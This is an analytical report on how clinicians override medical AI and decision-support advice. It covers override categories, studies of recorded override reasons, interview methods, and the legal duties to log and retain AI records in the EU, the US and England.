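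Phillips, writing for a British law firm, thinks negligence law can divide the blame more fairly. A court could find fault with a hospital that bought a tool without assessing it, or with a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy. She concedes that there is no body of English case law on medical AI, so neither doctors nor hospitals can predict how a court would rule.

In the United States, an AI developer may be able to shift blame to a clinician who failed to override its bad advice. It could argue that the clinician's failure was a "superseding cause", meaning later conduct by someone else that breaks the link between the defendant's actions and the harm. The California State Assembly's analysis of AB 2575 shows that an earlier version of the bill, like the one that reached the governor, would have barred that argument. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law*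 (2026) points out that the governor's veto message doesn't discuss this provision, so his view of it is unknown. Whether the defence would succeed should depend heavily on the five conditions, because it is hard to blame a clinician for not doing something she couldn't have done.

A serious objection is that we expect clinicians, as professionals, to refuse unsafe working conditions, or at least to report them. A surgeon who operated with dirty instruments could not defend herself by saying that the hospital had supplied them. Hart's refusal shows that a nurse can resist a protocol even when directly instructed to follow it.

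The reply is convincing when the clinician already knew about the problem. If the nurse had run out of time with the same two-minute timer on three earlier shifts and told nobody, she shares responsibility for the fourth failure, but for failing to report the timer rather than for what she did in those two minutes. The reply is much less convincing if she first encountered the problem that night, because she couldn't leave her patients in the middle of a shift. Hart also had a physician within earshot, which many nurses who refuse will not have. A reviewer should therefore look for incident reports and emails to managers. If she reported the timer and her managers left it in place, they bear most of the responsibility.

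### An override that had no effect

Now suppose the nurse notices the infusion message early and rejects the change at 100 seconds. Her screen shows "Rejected". But the network connection has dropped, so the pump never receives the rejection and raises the rate at 120 seconds. The patient's blood pressure climbs dangerously before anyone notices.

The nurse overrode the recommendation, since she received it and decided to reject it. She had the knowledge, time and authority to intervene, but could not because the control did not work. A reviewer who has only the AI tool's log will see a recommendation, an override and a harmed patient, and may conclude that rejecting the advice caused the harm. The pump's log would show that the patient received what the software had recommended.

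Her ability to intervene also depended on what she could have known. If the screen showed "Rejected", she had little reason to check the pump. If it showed "Sending" when she walked away, she had a hint that something was wrong and could have stopped the pump by hand.

The two logs can also mislead an investigator if their clocks differ. Suppose the nurse had instead rejected the change at 130 seconds, ten seconds after it ran. If the pump's clock is 15 seconds fast, its log will place the change at 135 seconds, and the change will appear to have run after the nurse rejected it. The investigator has to measure the difference between the clocks before deciding whether the nurse acted too late or the control failed, and should do so promptly, because a technician may reset them.

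Researchers studying how often nurses disagree with the software should count this case as an override, but if they are studying what happens to patients after an override, they should group this patient with those who received the software's dose.

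## Why the clinician overrode

A clinician who overrode advice she could have followed usually had a reason, and a reviewer will usually look for it in the software's override-reason field. That entry is good evidence of which option she selected, but the option may not reflect why she rejected the advice.

In an invented case, an AI tool in a general practice recommends a blood thinner to prevent a stroke in a 78-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. The doctor rejects the recommendation and picks "Will discuss with patient" from a list. Six weeks later the man has a stroke. The doctor tells a reviewer that he had fallen twice that winter and that she was afraid he would bleed. Explaining the drug would have taken ten minutes, and the appointment system shows that she was running 40 minutes late when she saw him.

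The clinician recorded "Will discuss with patient" as her reason, but later cited the risk of bleeding from the patient's falls. She needn't be lying, because she may have had the falls in mind and clicked whatever would close the window. Still, neither reason is necessarily the cause. A factor caused the override if she would have accepted the recommendation without it. If she would have prescribed the drug had she not been running late, then the delay was a cause, even if she never thought about the time. This test fails if the falls and the delay would each have been enough alone, because removing either one would not have changed her decision, and both would wrongly be ruled out as causes.

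### Five categories of override

In April 2026 Singh and colleagues proposed sorting overrides by what set the clinician and the software apart.

| Category | Source of the difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something the software doesn't | The patient says he has stopped taking his tablets, which isn't in the chart |
| Judgment | Both have the same information, but the clinician disagrees | An experienced internist declines a heart failure drug because of high potassium |
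| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | There is no time to counsel the patient today, so it waits a week |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient instead |

The doctor's override in the invented case could belong in any of three rows. If the falls were missing from the data the tool read, the reason was context. If the tool had the falls and she gave them more weight, it was judgment. If she had no time, it was workflow. The as-known state of the patient's data can separate context from judgment, but it can't rule out workflow.

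Clinicians don't label their own overrides in this way, so Singh and colleagues warn that the category has to be inferred. They would infer it from what the clinician did instead of following the recommendation, her past overrides, her colleagues' responses to the same advice, and any reason she recorded. Because this evidence often conflicts, they would have a program assign each category a probability rather than choose one.

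Comparing a clinician's override rate with those of other clinicians can mislead a reviewer about a single override. Singh and colleagues give illustrative override rates for the heart failure drug of 15% among experienced internists and 80% among early-career nurse practitioners. Suppose both groups see similar patients and the internists are always right. Then up to 15 of every 80 overrides by the nurse practitioners are ones an internist would also have made, and a reviewer who attributed all 80 to inexperience could be wrong about nearly one in five.

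The capability category has another weakness as evidence. The proposed system estimates a clinician's capability from how well its own model of good treatment predicts her decisions, so a clinician who often disagrees with the model gets a low score. If the dispute is about whether she or the software was right, using that score as evidence partly assumes that the software was. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would check the model against patients' outcomes, though they concede that separating a treatment's effect from differences between patients takes careful statistical work.

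The framework grew out of a single deployment by their company, Altitude. It is meant for training software, so some of its choices don't suit an investigator. For example, it gives workflow overrides no weight because they don't show which treatment is better. A hospital might learn the most from these overrides, since a series of them for lack of time is evidence about staffing.

The list also has no obvious place for a doctor who has stopped trusting the tool after a string of false alarms. It has no row for money either, which Singh and colleagues treat as a separate variable. They point out that where insurers pay for each visit, a referral to cardiology brings in fees and spares the referring doctor a perceived legal risk. Few doctors would record either motive as their reason for overriding the tool.

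### What clinicians recorded when they overrode drug alerts

Most of the evidence on recorded reasons comes from older, rule-based warnings, especially those about drug interactions. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected a year of these alerts from ten US sites. Prescribers overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts and gave a coded reason for 71% of the overrides. The sites offered 177 different reasons in total; some sites offered three and one offered 100. The most common choice was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions, but only five sites offered such an option, so doctors at the other five who intended to do the same had to pick something else. The totals also need caution because a single site supplied two-thirds of the recorded reasons.

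Some of these reasons cannot be the real ones. In 84,911 overrides, about 4% of those with a reason, prescribers chose an option unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT Pregnant". Many sites used one list of reasons for every kind of drug alert. Wright and colleagues suspect that users faced with a long list may pick an item at random. If so, there must be well over 84,911 random picks, because a reason picked at random will often happen to fit.

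Typing a reason doesn't guarantee a better record. At the two Saudi hospitals described earlier, clinicians typed something for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC", according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

An older natural experiment compared two inpatient prescribing systems that used the same drug-interaction database. One offered a list of override reasons, while the other had physicians type their own. Over a year and 15,636 alerts, the reasons chosen from the list matched the typed ones in only 46% of cases. Physicians who typed often explained why they considered the alert inappropriate, and many of their reasons weren't on the other system's list. They also wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways, which helps explain why hospitals prefer lists.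 Because the study compared two sites rather than two accounts of the same override, it doesn't show that 54% of clicked reasons are false, but it does suggest that the way physicians are asked for a reason affects the reason they give.

The position of an option on the screen also affects how often doctors use it. *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* describes antibiotic software in two Swiss hospital systems. At one centre, doctors had to type "Other" to open a box where they could explain in their own words why the patient needed an antibiotic, and very few did. The same centre displayed "other" openly in its list of reasons for departing from the software's advice, and collected considerably more free text there.

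### Reasons that are really promises

Many recorded reasons describe what the clinician planned to do next, not why she rejected the advice. In the kidney-disease study, Samal and colleagues list 283 overrides with "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", 188 with "will review chart", 179 with "will discuss with patient" and 11 with "will order different dose". These make up 661 of the 742 overrides, or 89%. None of these reasons states what was wrong with the recommendation, though repeating the measurement suggests that the doctor doubted the reading.

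A promise does have one advantage for a reviewer, which is that she can check it. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, did this for drug-interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. They took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides from each, 496 in all. The prescribers had chosen "will monitor as recommended" in 218 of them (43.9%). An expert panel screened the overrides and judged 158 inappropriate. (The paper calls this over a third, but it is 32%.)

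The researchers then read the charts for the overrides that had passed the screening. In 121 of these, the prescriber had promised monitoring, so the researchers looked for the relevant test within a set period, such as two weeks for digoxin or twelve for lithium. Only 43 of the promises (35.5%) had led to monitoring. Prescribers kept their promises to adjust the dose more often, in 21 of 35 cases (60%).

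A doctor who broke a promise may still have meant it when she made it. She may have forgotten, or the patient may not have come back. The sample also came from the heaviest overriders, who may follow up less often than their colleagues. A missing reason is just as hard to interpret. In 80 cases the prescriber had chosen "other" and typed nothing. The reviewers found a potential reason in the notes for 70 of them, but it may not have been the prescriber's reason.

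In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, "will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overriding both allergy and interaction alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 6,551 overrides at one hospital. Physicians said they would monitor the patient in 33.0% of these overrides and adjust the dose in 27.1%, and they gave no reason in 13%.

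An option that clinicians rarely choose may be more informative. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined the intensive care units of an American hospital, where clinicians could override an alert without explanation or choose from up to six reasons. Only 22 of 493 clinicians chose "Inaccurate warning", and they did so for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Two reviewers read the charts for the 93 that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions, and they agreed with the clinician in 61. Some of the alerts were plainly wrong, including an allergy warning that appeared because the software matched the saline in a new order with the saline in heparin, which was on the patient's list of allergies.

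All 15 overrides of drug-interaction alerts failed the review, but this isn't good evidence that the clinicians chose the label "Inaccurate warning" carelessly. The reviewers counted an interaction alert as accurate if the combination could harm the patient, however rarely. Most of the 15 concerned heart rhythm disturbances, and intensive care staff monitor patients closely, so a doctor may have used the label to mean "not a problem here". According to the paper, an interview could have identified what the clinicians took into account.

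### Why clinicians reject AI advice

Recent studies of AI tools count disagreements more often than they explain them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists' disagreement with software that detects blood clots in the lungs fell sharply in the first two years and then levelled off. The paper suggests automation bias as one possible explanation, meaning that the radiologists gradually came to rely on the software too much. They could also have learned when the software was right, and disagreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

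Knowing who was right helps a little in explaining an override. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own. Junior residents' final diagnoses were correct in 8 of their 48 rejections, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 11 of 26 for professors. The junior residents' lower accuracy seems to fit the capability category. But a junior resident might have rejected the AI's diagnosis because they misread the image, distrusted the software, or spotted something real (as at least some of the eight presumably did), and we can't tell which from the counts.

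The best evidence on why clinicians override comes from *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), in which 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients from archived hospital records. For three patients, an AI tool recommended amounts of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when the tool's advice differed from what most doctors had done. The clinicians' choices fully matched the advice about 42% of the time when they could see it and 33% of the time when they couldn't, so much of the agreement was probably coincidence, as with the kidney-disease alert.

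From the transcripts, the researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups.

| Behaviour | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7 | The advice affected none of their decisions |
| Negotiated | 12 | They weighed parts of the advice separately and could follow, change or postpone each |
| Considered | 3 | They either followed the advice or decided on their own |
| Relied | 2 | They accepted at least part of the advice every time |

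The clinicians' comments also give reasons for the behaviour these groups describe. Eleven said they would want to examine the patient at the bedside, for instance by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. An override based on such findings would draw on context the tool didn't have. Eight expected the AI to follow the treatment guidelines, which call for fluid before vasopressors, and some dismissed advice that skipped the fluid. Others objected to the doses, and one compared 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The dose was low because the tool sorted past treatment into five levels, and doctors had given little fluid in most of the four-hour periods it learned from. That clinician was therefore rejecting a side effect of the tool's design as much as a medical judgment about the patient.

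A record can easily omit partial agreement. One clinician didn't necessarily disagree with the recommended vasopressor, but would give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient failed to respond. An order log would show this as a rejected vasopressor. Another gave fluid as planned but said the advice had prompted more thought about vasopressors than usual, an influence the log would not show.

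Thinking aloud captures clinicians' reasons before anyone knows how the patient fared, which a later interview can't guarantee, but it still depends on what they choose to say. Sivaraman and colleagues classed clinicians as ignoring the advice if nothing in the transcript suggested that it had influenced them. In 3 of the 21 decisions made by this group, the clinician never mentioned the advice. The clinicians also saw the patients only as data on a screen, and their decisions had no consequences for anyone.

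What doctors do after an override can leave firmer evidence of their reasons. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* reports that cardiologists most often said they would order more tests if an AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease. Others said they would consult a colleague or review the patient's data again. These answers were about hypothetical cases, but if a cardiologist says she doubted the AI's result, a further test ordered ten minutes after the override makes her claim more believable.

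### Interviewing the clinician afterwards

If the record is thin, somebody has to ask her. The critical decision method is an interview technique that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s from work with fire commanders, who made fast decisions and struggled to explain them. Applied to the invented case, it would go roughly like this:

1. The doctor tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewer records it before showing her any documents.
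2. They build a timeline together, covering when the patient came in, when the recommendation appeared and when she dismissed it. The interviewer notes where it conflicts with the logs.
3. They return to the moment of the decision. The interviewer asks what she had noticed, what she knew about the patient, what else she considered doing and what she was trying to achieve.
4. The interviewer changes one fact at a time. Would she have prescribed the drug if he had never fallen? What if she had been running on time?

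Step 4 turns the definition of a cause into questions for the clinician. Her answers are only her opinion of what she would have done, and by now she has a good reason to prefer one answer.

Replay-cued recall gives the doctor's memory more help. Researchers record people at work, often with a head-mounted camera, then play the recording back and ask them what they were thinking at each point. Few hospitals will have a recording, but an investigator could show the doctor the stored screens in order, stopping before anything she couldn't have known at the time.

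A replay can give the clinician false memories. After seeing a stored screen, she may sincerely "remember" a warning she never read. It is safer to finish the ordinary interview before the replay and to keep the two accounts separate. If she mentions the falls only after the replay has shown her a letter about them, the reviewer should give that reason less weight.

### Whether people know their own reasons

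The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised a deeper objection in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they praised its quality, and nearly all of them denied that its position could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour often have no access to its causes and offer a plausible theory instead, much as an onlooker would.

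If they are right, the doctor's account may add very little. Almost any doctor would suggest the risk of bleeding if asked why a colleague hadn't prescribed a blood thinner to an elderly man who falls.

The problem also arises with AI advice. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians often agreed with information from the AI after the fact but denied that it had influenced their decision. The researchers accepted the denials and didn't count those cases as the AI confirming a plan. They may have been right, but a clinician's denial alone doesn't show whether the information influenced the decision.

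In one reply, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report what they were attending to far more reliably than what caused their behaviour. This favours narrow questions such as "What did you know about his falls?", which a clinician can answer from memory, over questions such as "Why didn't you prescribe it?", which encourage the clinician to theorise about the cause.

An investigator can also look for corroboration. The audit log might show that the doctor opened a letter about the falls two minutes before she rejected the advice, or her note from that day might mention them. Either would be good evidence that she had the falls in mind, though not that she rejected the advice because of them.

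Her other decisions may say more about the cause than she can. Suppose that over the past year she rejected this recommendation for 60% of patients when she was running late and 20% when she was on time. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, 40 of every 60 rejections in late clinics happened because of the delay:

(60 − 20) / 60 = 67%

On that evidence alone, there is a two-in-three chance that she would have prescribed the drug if she had been on time. But that figure is an average, and a patient with two recent falls is atypical. Her explanation would look much stronger if she had rejected the drug for nearly every patient who had fallen, whether or not she was running late.

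Experiments can avoid self-report by recording the decision before and after the advice appears. The sepsis simulation described earlier did this, and according to *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%). A hospital could also ask clinicians to enter a plan before the software displays its own. This would show whether the advice changed the plan, but it would slow every decision, and some clinicians might defend a plan only because they had committed to it.

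How much the objection matters depends on who is asking. A court mainly wants to know whether a competent doctor could have withheld the drug from this patient, and two falls may justify that regardless of why she did it. The developer and the hospital need to know what actually caused the override. If it was the delay, adding falls to the model's data wouldn't prevent the next one.

### Recording the reason at the time

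Asking clinicians for their reasons at the time of the override avoids most of these difficulties, if they will answer. Singh and colleagues would limit the response to one or two clicks, because they think even ten seconds of structured input would be intolerable on a busy platform. They estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients gets 400 to 600 recommendations a week. If she rejected 250 out of 500 and took ten seconds to explain each rejection, she would spend about 42 minutes a week on explanations.

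Singh and colleagues want the software to link each rejected recommendation to what the clinician then ordered for that patient. This is the most useful addition, and it takes the clinician no extra work. In the invented case, "Will discuss with patient" would look like a real plan if a booked appointment followed. If the system held no appointment, message or new order by the time of the stroke, the reviewer would have reason to doubt it.

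Short lists of reasons have some experimental support. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, had 20 prescribers use two versions of an alert in a simulation. The prescribers gave more reasons that met the researchers' criteria for clinical appropriateness when they had a menu instead of a free-text box. The new version also changed the alert's timing and navigation, so the menu may not explain all of the improvement. An appropriate reason also isn't necessarily the true one, because a doctor who had no good reason can pick one from the menu.

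Wright and colleagues recommend offering a few override reasons written for the specific alert, with room for an optional comment. They would also let a doctor who intends to monitor the patient order the test from the alert, since the options they studied "simply log the user's intent". A doctor who defers to the pharmacist would have to name them, and the pharmacist would then have to approve the order. A hospital should also keep a copy of each version of the list of reasons. Sites don't consistently record changes to their screens, so Wright and colleagues couldn't find out how many reasons users had seen without scrolling.

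Whatever options a list offers, clinicians won't answer honestly if the answer could be used against them. Singh and colleagues mention "not comfortable initiating" as a possible option, which would identify capability overrides directly. They also propose a dashboard that shows supervisors where each clinician has gaps. A nurse practitioner who knew about the dashboard would have a strong reason to click "patient preference" instead. Wright and colleagues note that hospitals collect reasons partly as documentation for malpractice claims and partly to make prescribers justify themselves. Both purposes encourage prescribers to give reasons that sound good, which makes the reasons less useful for finding out what went wrong.

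The timing of the question is also a compromise. When the clinician clicks to override, her memory is fresh but she wants to close the window. Months later she has time to think, but she also knows the outcome and may have a lawyer. The end of the clinic session may be the best time to ask for any answer longer than a click, since she is no longer holding up a patient and usually doesn't yet know how the case will turn out. To limit the extra work, the hospital could ask for a sentence or two on a random sample of overrides and on every override of the most serious warnings.

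Better data on AI tools may come from studies that combine these methods. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* plans to analyse both typed override comments and interviews with primary care clinicians about a machine-learning alert for opioid overdose. The clinicians may also see an older alert during the trial, so it could be hard to tell which one their general opinions are about. A comment typed into an alert is tied to that alert and carries a date. If the doctor in the invented case had written "two falls, worried about bleeding, see again in a fortnight" on the evening of the appointment, the comment would show that she had considered the falls before the stroke.

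## What must be recorded, kept and disclosed

A comment like that one helps a reviewer only if somebody kept it and the reviewer can obtain it. Both depend largely on the law. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for other purposes, and none of those below requires a hospital to keep all five elements of the decision context.

| Rule | What it helps to establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
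| EU AI Act, logging | Parts of the AI's output | The display; the clinician's reason |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Whether clinicians in general could intervene | Whether this clinician could on the day |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Any element on which the developer holds evidence | Evidence that only the hospital holds |
| US certification of health records | The response to a rule-based alert, sometimes the reason | Predictive models; the display; the confidence |
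| FDA decision-support guidance | What the clinician could have learned about the tool | Any record of a single patient |
| US discovery | Any element on which a record survives | Deleted records; protected reviews |

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Most software that supports diagnosis or treatment falls into this class, because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, usually the hospital. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) set out the hospital's duties in a ten-step guide.

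Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, to the developer's monitoring after sale or to the hospital's monitoring. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article also lists specific items to record, including the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for medical AI. A developer could therefore argue that a dosing tool complies if it logs errors and software updates, even if it doesn't log the creatinine value it read or the dose it recommended. A hospital that wants those details should require them in its contract.

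Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the hospital each to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the hospital may control very few of these logs. Both articles cover only logs that the AI system itself generates, so they usually won't cover the health record's audit log, which might show whether the doctor opened the recommendation.

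Under Article 14, the rule on human oversight, people must be able to override the system, and its design must help them interpret the output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. This matters for how confidence is displayed, since a raw score shown as a percentage is easy to misread. The system must also have a stop button or something similar where appropriate and proportionate. The infusion tool without a pause button would be hard to defend under this rule.

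Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dennstädt and colleagues infer that hospitals need to train staff to recognise the software's errors. Training records and staffing rotas could therefore serve as evidence of compliance, but a hospital with excellent records could still leave a nurse too little time to check a recommendation on a particular night.

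None of these articles requires anyone to record why a clinician overrode the software. The duty to report serious incidents may not help either, because it concerns incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead to harm. If a doctor rejects a sound recommendation and the patient has a stroke, the hospital may well decide that the software caused no reportable incident, and the logs would then be routinely deleted.

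Article 86 of the Act gives patients a narrow right to request an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. Dennstädt and colleagues mistakenly cite Article 26 for this. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, rather than medical devices in general. It applies only to decisions based on the AI's output, so a patient whose doctor rejected the output would have a weak claim.

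Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The second group includes medical devices, so the August 2028 date applies to most diagnostic and treatment software. A tool already on the market by then will generally be exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly.

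A reviewer examining an override from early 2027 therefore can't find the hospital in breach of Article 12 or 26. Hospitals may welcome the delay. In an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

### Claims against the developer in Europe

The new Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defect even if nobody proves carelessness. Software counts as a product, and Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) points out that companies which embed AI in medical devices or apps count as manufacturers. A doctor's treatment decision is a service, so national law still governs claims against the doctor.

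A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is a raw log.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

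- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

A further presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case because the technology is complex. They still have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

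In the case of the nurse whose screen showed "Rejected" while the pump raised the dose anyway, if the patient sued the developer, the court could order it to produce its record of the message to the pump. If the developer refused, the court would presume a defect, and it might find an obvious malfunction even if the developer complied. The developer couldn't reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that the nurse should have checked the pump, because the directive doesn't let a third party's conduct reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The developer might still try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

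According to the directive's preamble, a lack of legally required logging can itself trigger the presumption of defect, which gives developers a strong reason to log. But the AI Act's logging duty, Article 12, doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so for nearly 20 months claimants will be able to use the directive but not Article 12.

The directive's main weakness for reconstructing an override is that it covers only evidence held by the defendant. A claimant suing the developer would have to use national procedure to get the hospital's audit log or the doctor's recorded reason for the override. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive whose disclosure rules would have covered claims against users such as hospitals, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

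### What American rules secure

The closest American equivalent to a duty to record overrides is the criterion for decision support interventions in the certification rules for electronic health records, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). It requires certified software to let users give feedback on an intervention and to let selected staff export that feedback. The export must include at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comment the user gave.

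The feedback requirement leaves large gaps in the record of overrides. It covers only "evidence-based" interventions, the regulator's term for rule-based ones, and not predictive models. The minimum list of fields doesn't include the patient, so if a doctor dismissed the same alert for two patients on one day, an export with only the required fields wouldn't show which dismissal belonged to which patient. The rule requires companies that sell certified software to provide the feedback function, but it doesn't require hospitals to use it or keep the data.

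For predictive models, the criterion instead requires descriptive information, often called a model card, such as the intended use, the training data and measures of performance. A model card could show what the doctor could have learned about the tool's accuracy before she rejected its advice. In December 2025 the health IT office proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model-card requirements. The proposal has no effect unless it is finalized, so a reviewer should check which text was in force on the day of the override. If the requirement is removed, evidence about the confidence the tool displayed will depend more on what the hospital negotiated with its vendor.

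The FDA's decision-support guidance recommends that developers who want to stay outside device regulation explain the software's inputs, methods and validation in plain language. Like a model card, this documentation describes the tool in general. The guidance is not binding and doesn't require a log of individual recommendations.

When software does count as a device, a hospital must also report a death to the FDA within ten working days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to it, including through user error. But important tools can fall outside these rules. Cognizant gives the example of Epic's sepsis model, which had no FDA clearance and missed 67% of septic patients in an outside validation. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices. AdvaMed, which represents device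 makers, wants the framework to avoid monitoring duties that are unrelated to a product's actual risk.

State laws have concentrated on human oversight. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) cites an advocacy group's count of 115 AI measures that legislatures in 30 states passed in 2026. Eight states limited insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based on AI alone. Laws of this kind, like California's AB 1979, support clinicians' authority to disagree with AI, but that authority doesn't create a record of how they used it.

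### Getting the records in an American lawsuit

In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other, a claimant can usually get any relevant record if the request is proportionate and no privilege applies. Courts have applied this to audit trails. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court required a hospital to hand over the audit trail for a patient's care after surgery, noting that the trail was likely to yield information about that care and that the request covered only a short period.

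The same approach should work for AI records. A demand for every recommendation about one patient on 3 March, with the screens and responses, is much harder to resist than a demand for "all AI data", which invites an objection about cost. If the vendor holds the output, the claimant can subpoena it, and a court can limit who sees any trade secrets. The licence is also worth requesting. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case about a heart-screening tool in which the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

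Patients can request their own records without suing. The federal right of access covers records that a provider uses to make decisions about the patient, which usually excludes audit logs. It arguably also covers an AI recommendation that the doctor considered and rejected, because she used it to make a decision, but a hospital could dispute that.

Privilege protects some of the most informative material. Nearly every state shields the deliberations of peer-review committees from discovery to some degree, so that doctors will speak openly about colleagues' mistakes. A 2005 federal law also protects material that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports of errors. Neither protection covers an ordinary record just because a committee has read it. If a doctor types "worried about bleeding" into the chart and later tells a peer-review committee that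 she was also running late, the claimant's lawyer can get the typed comment and the appointment log, but probably not her statement to the committee. The lawyer can still ask her under oath whether she was running late.

The protection has exceptions. Federal courts have often declined to apply state peer-review privilege to claims under federal law, and Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse incidents. A hospital therefore shouldn't promise clinicians that what they tell a reviewer will stay confidential.

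### How long the records last

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk AI system in the EU | 6 months |
| A developer's technical documentation under the AI Act | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Medical records in US hospitals that take part in Medicare | 5 years |
| Security documentation under HIPAA, the US health privacy law | 6 years |
| Adult hospital records in the NHS in England | 8 years after the patient was last seen |

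HIPAA's six-year retention period covers written policies and the actions that the security rules require hospitals to document, but it is debatable whether that includes every raw audit log. It is also unclear from the rules on medical records whether a rejected AI recommendation is part of the record.

Six months is far too short a time to keep logs for most disputes. Claimants under the Product Liability Directive have three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. The outer limit is generally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. Suppose a doctor in an EU country rejects a recommended blood thinner on 1 March 2029 and the patient has a stroke in mid-April. If the practice keeps its AI logs for only six months, it can delete the record of the recommendation on 1 September. If it does,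 a solicitor who writes in November, well within the time limit, will find that only the technical documentation remains.

In the United States, a hospital must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A federal court will generally not punish it for deleting them before then under a routine schedule. If the hospital deletes them later, the court must find that it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling a jury to assume the records were unfavorable to the hospital. Most malpractice cases are heard in state courts, whose rules vary. In the stroke case, the safest course would be to preserve the AI records in April, when somebody learned that a patient had been seriously harmed after an override, without waiting for a complaint.

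*AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, argues that neither internal reviewers nor courts can determine causes without the model's version, output and indications of uncertainty. It is unclear how many hospitals keep these records. AI Health Pulse, a newsletter, claims that fewer than one in five health systems require staff to document the inputs, the model version or the confidence score. It attributes this to research in *npj Digital Medicine* but gives no title, authors or date, so the figure is not reliable evidence unless someone traces the survey.

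### What doctors' organisations want

In a June 2026 paper, Medical Protection calls for law reform to protect clinicians whose decisions AI has influenced. It points to a gap in the law of England and Wales, where courts have not treated software as a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to Phillips, a legal taskforce thought that AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, would be covered, but standalone AI generally would not. A patient harmed by a standalone dosing tool would therefore usually have to prove negligence, and the doctor is the easiest person to sue. The Law Commission plans to review the subject.

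Closing the gap would give patients another party to sue. It might also produce better evidence, depending on whether Parliament copied the EU's disclosure rules as well as its definition of a product.

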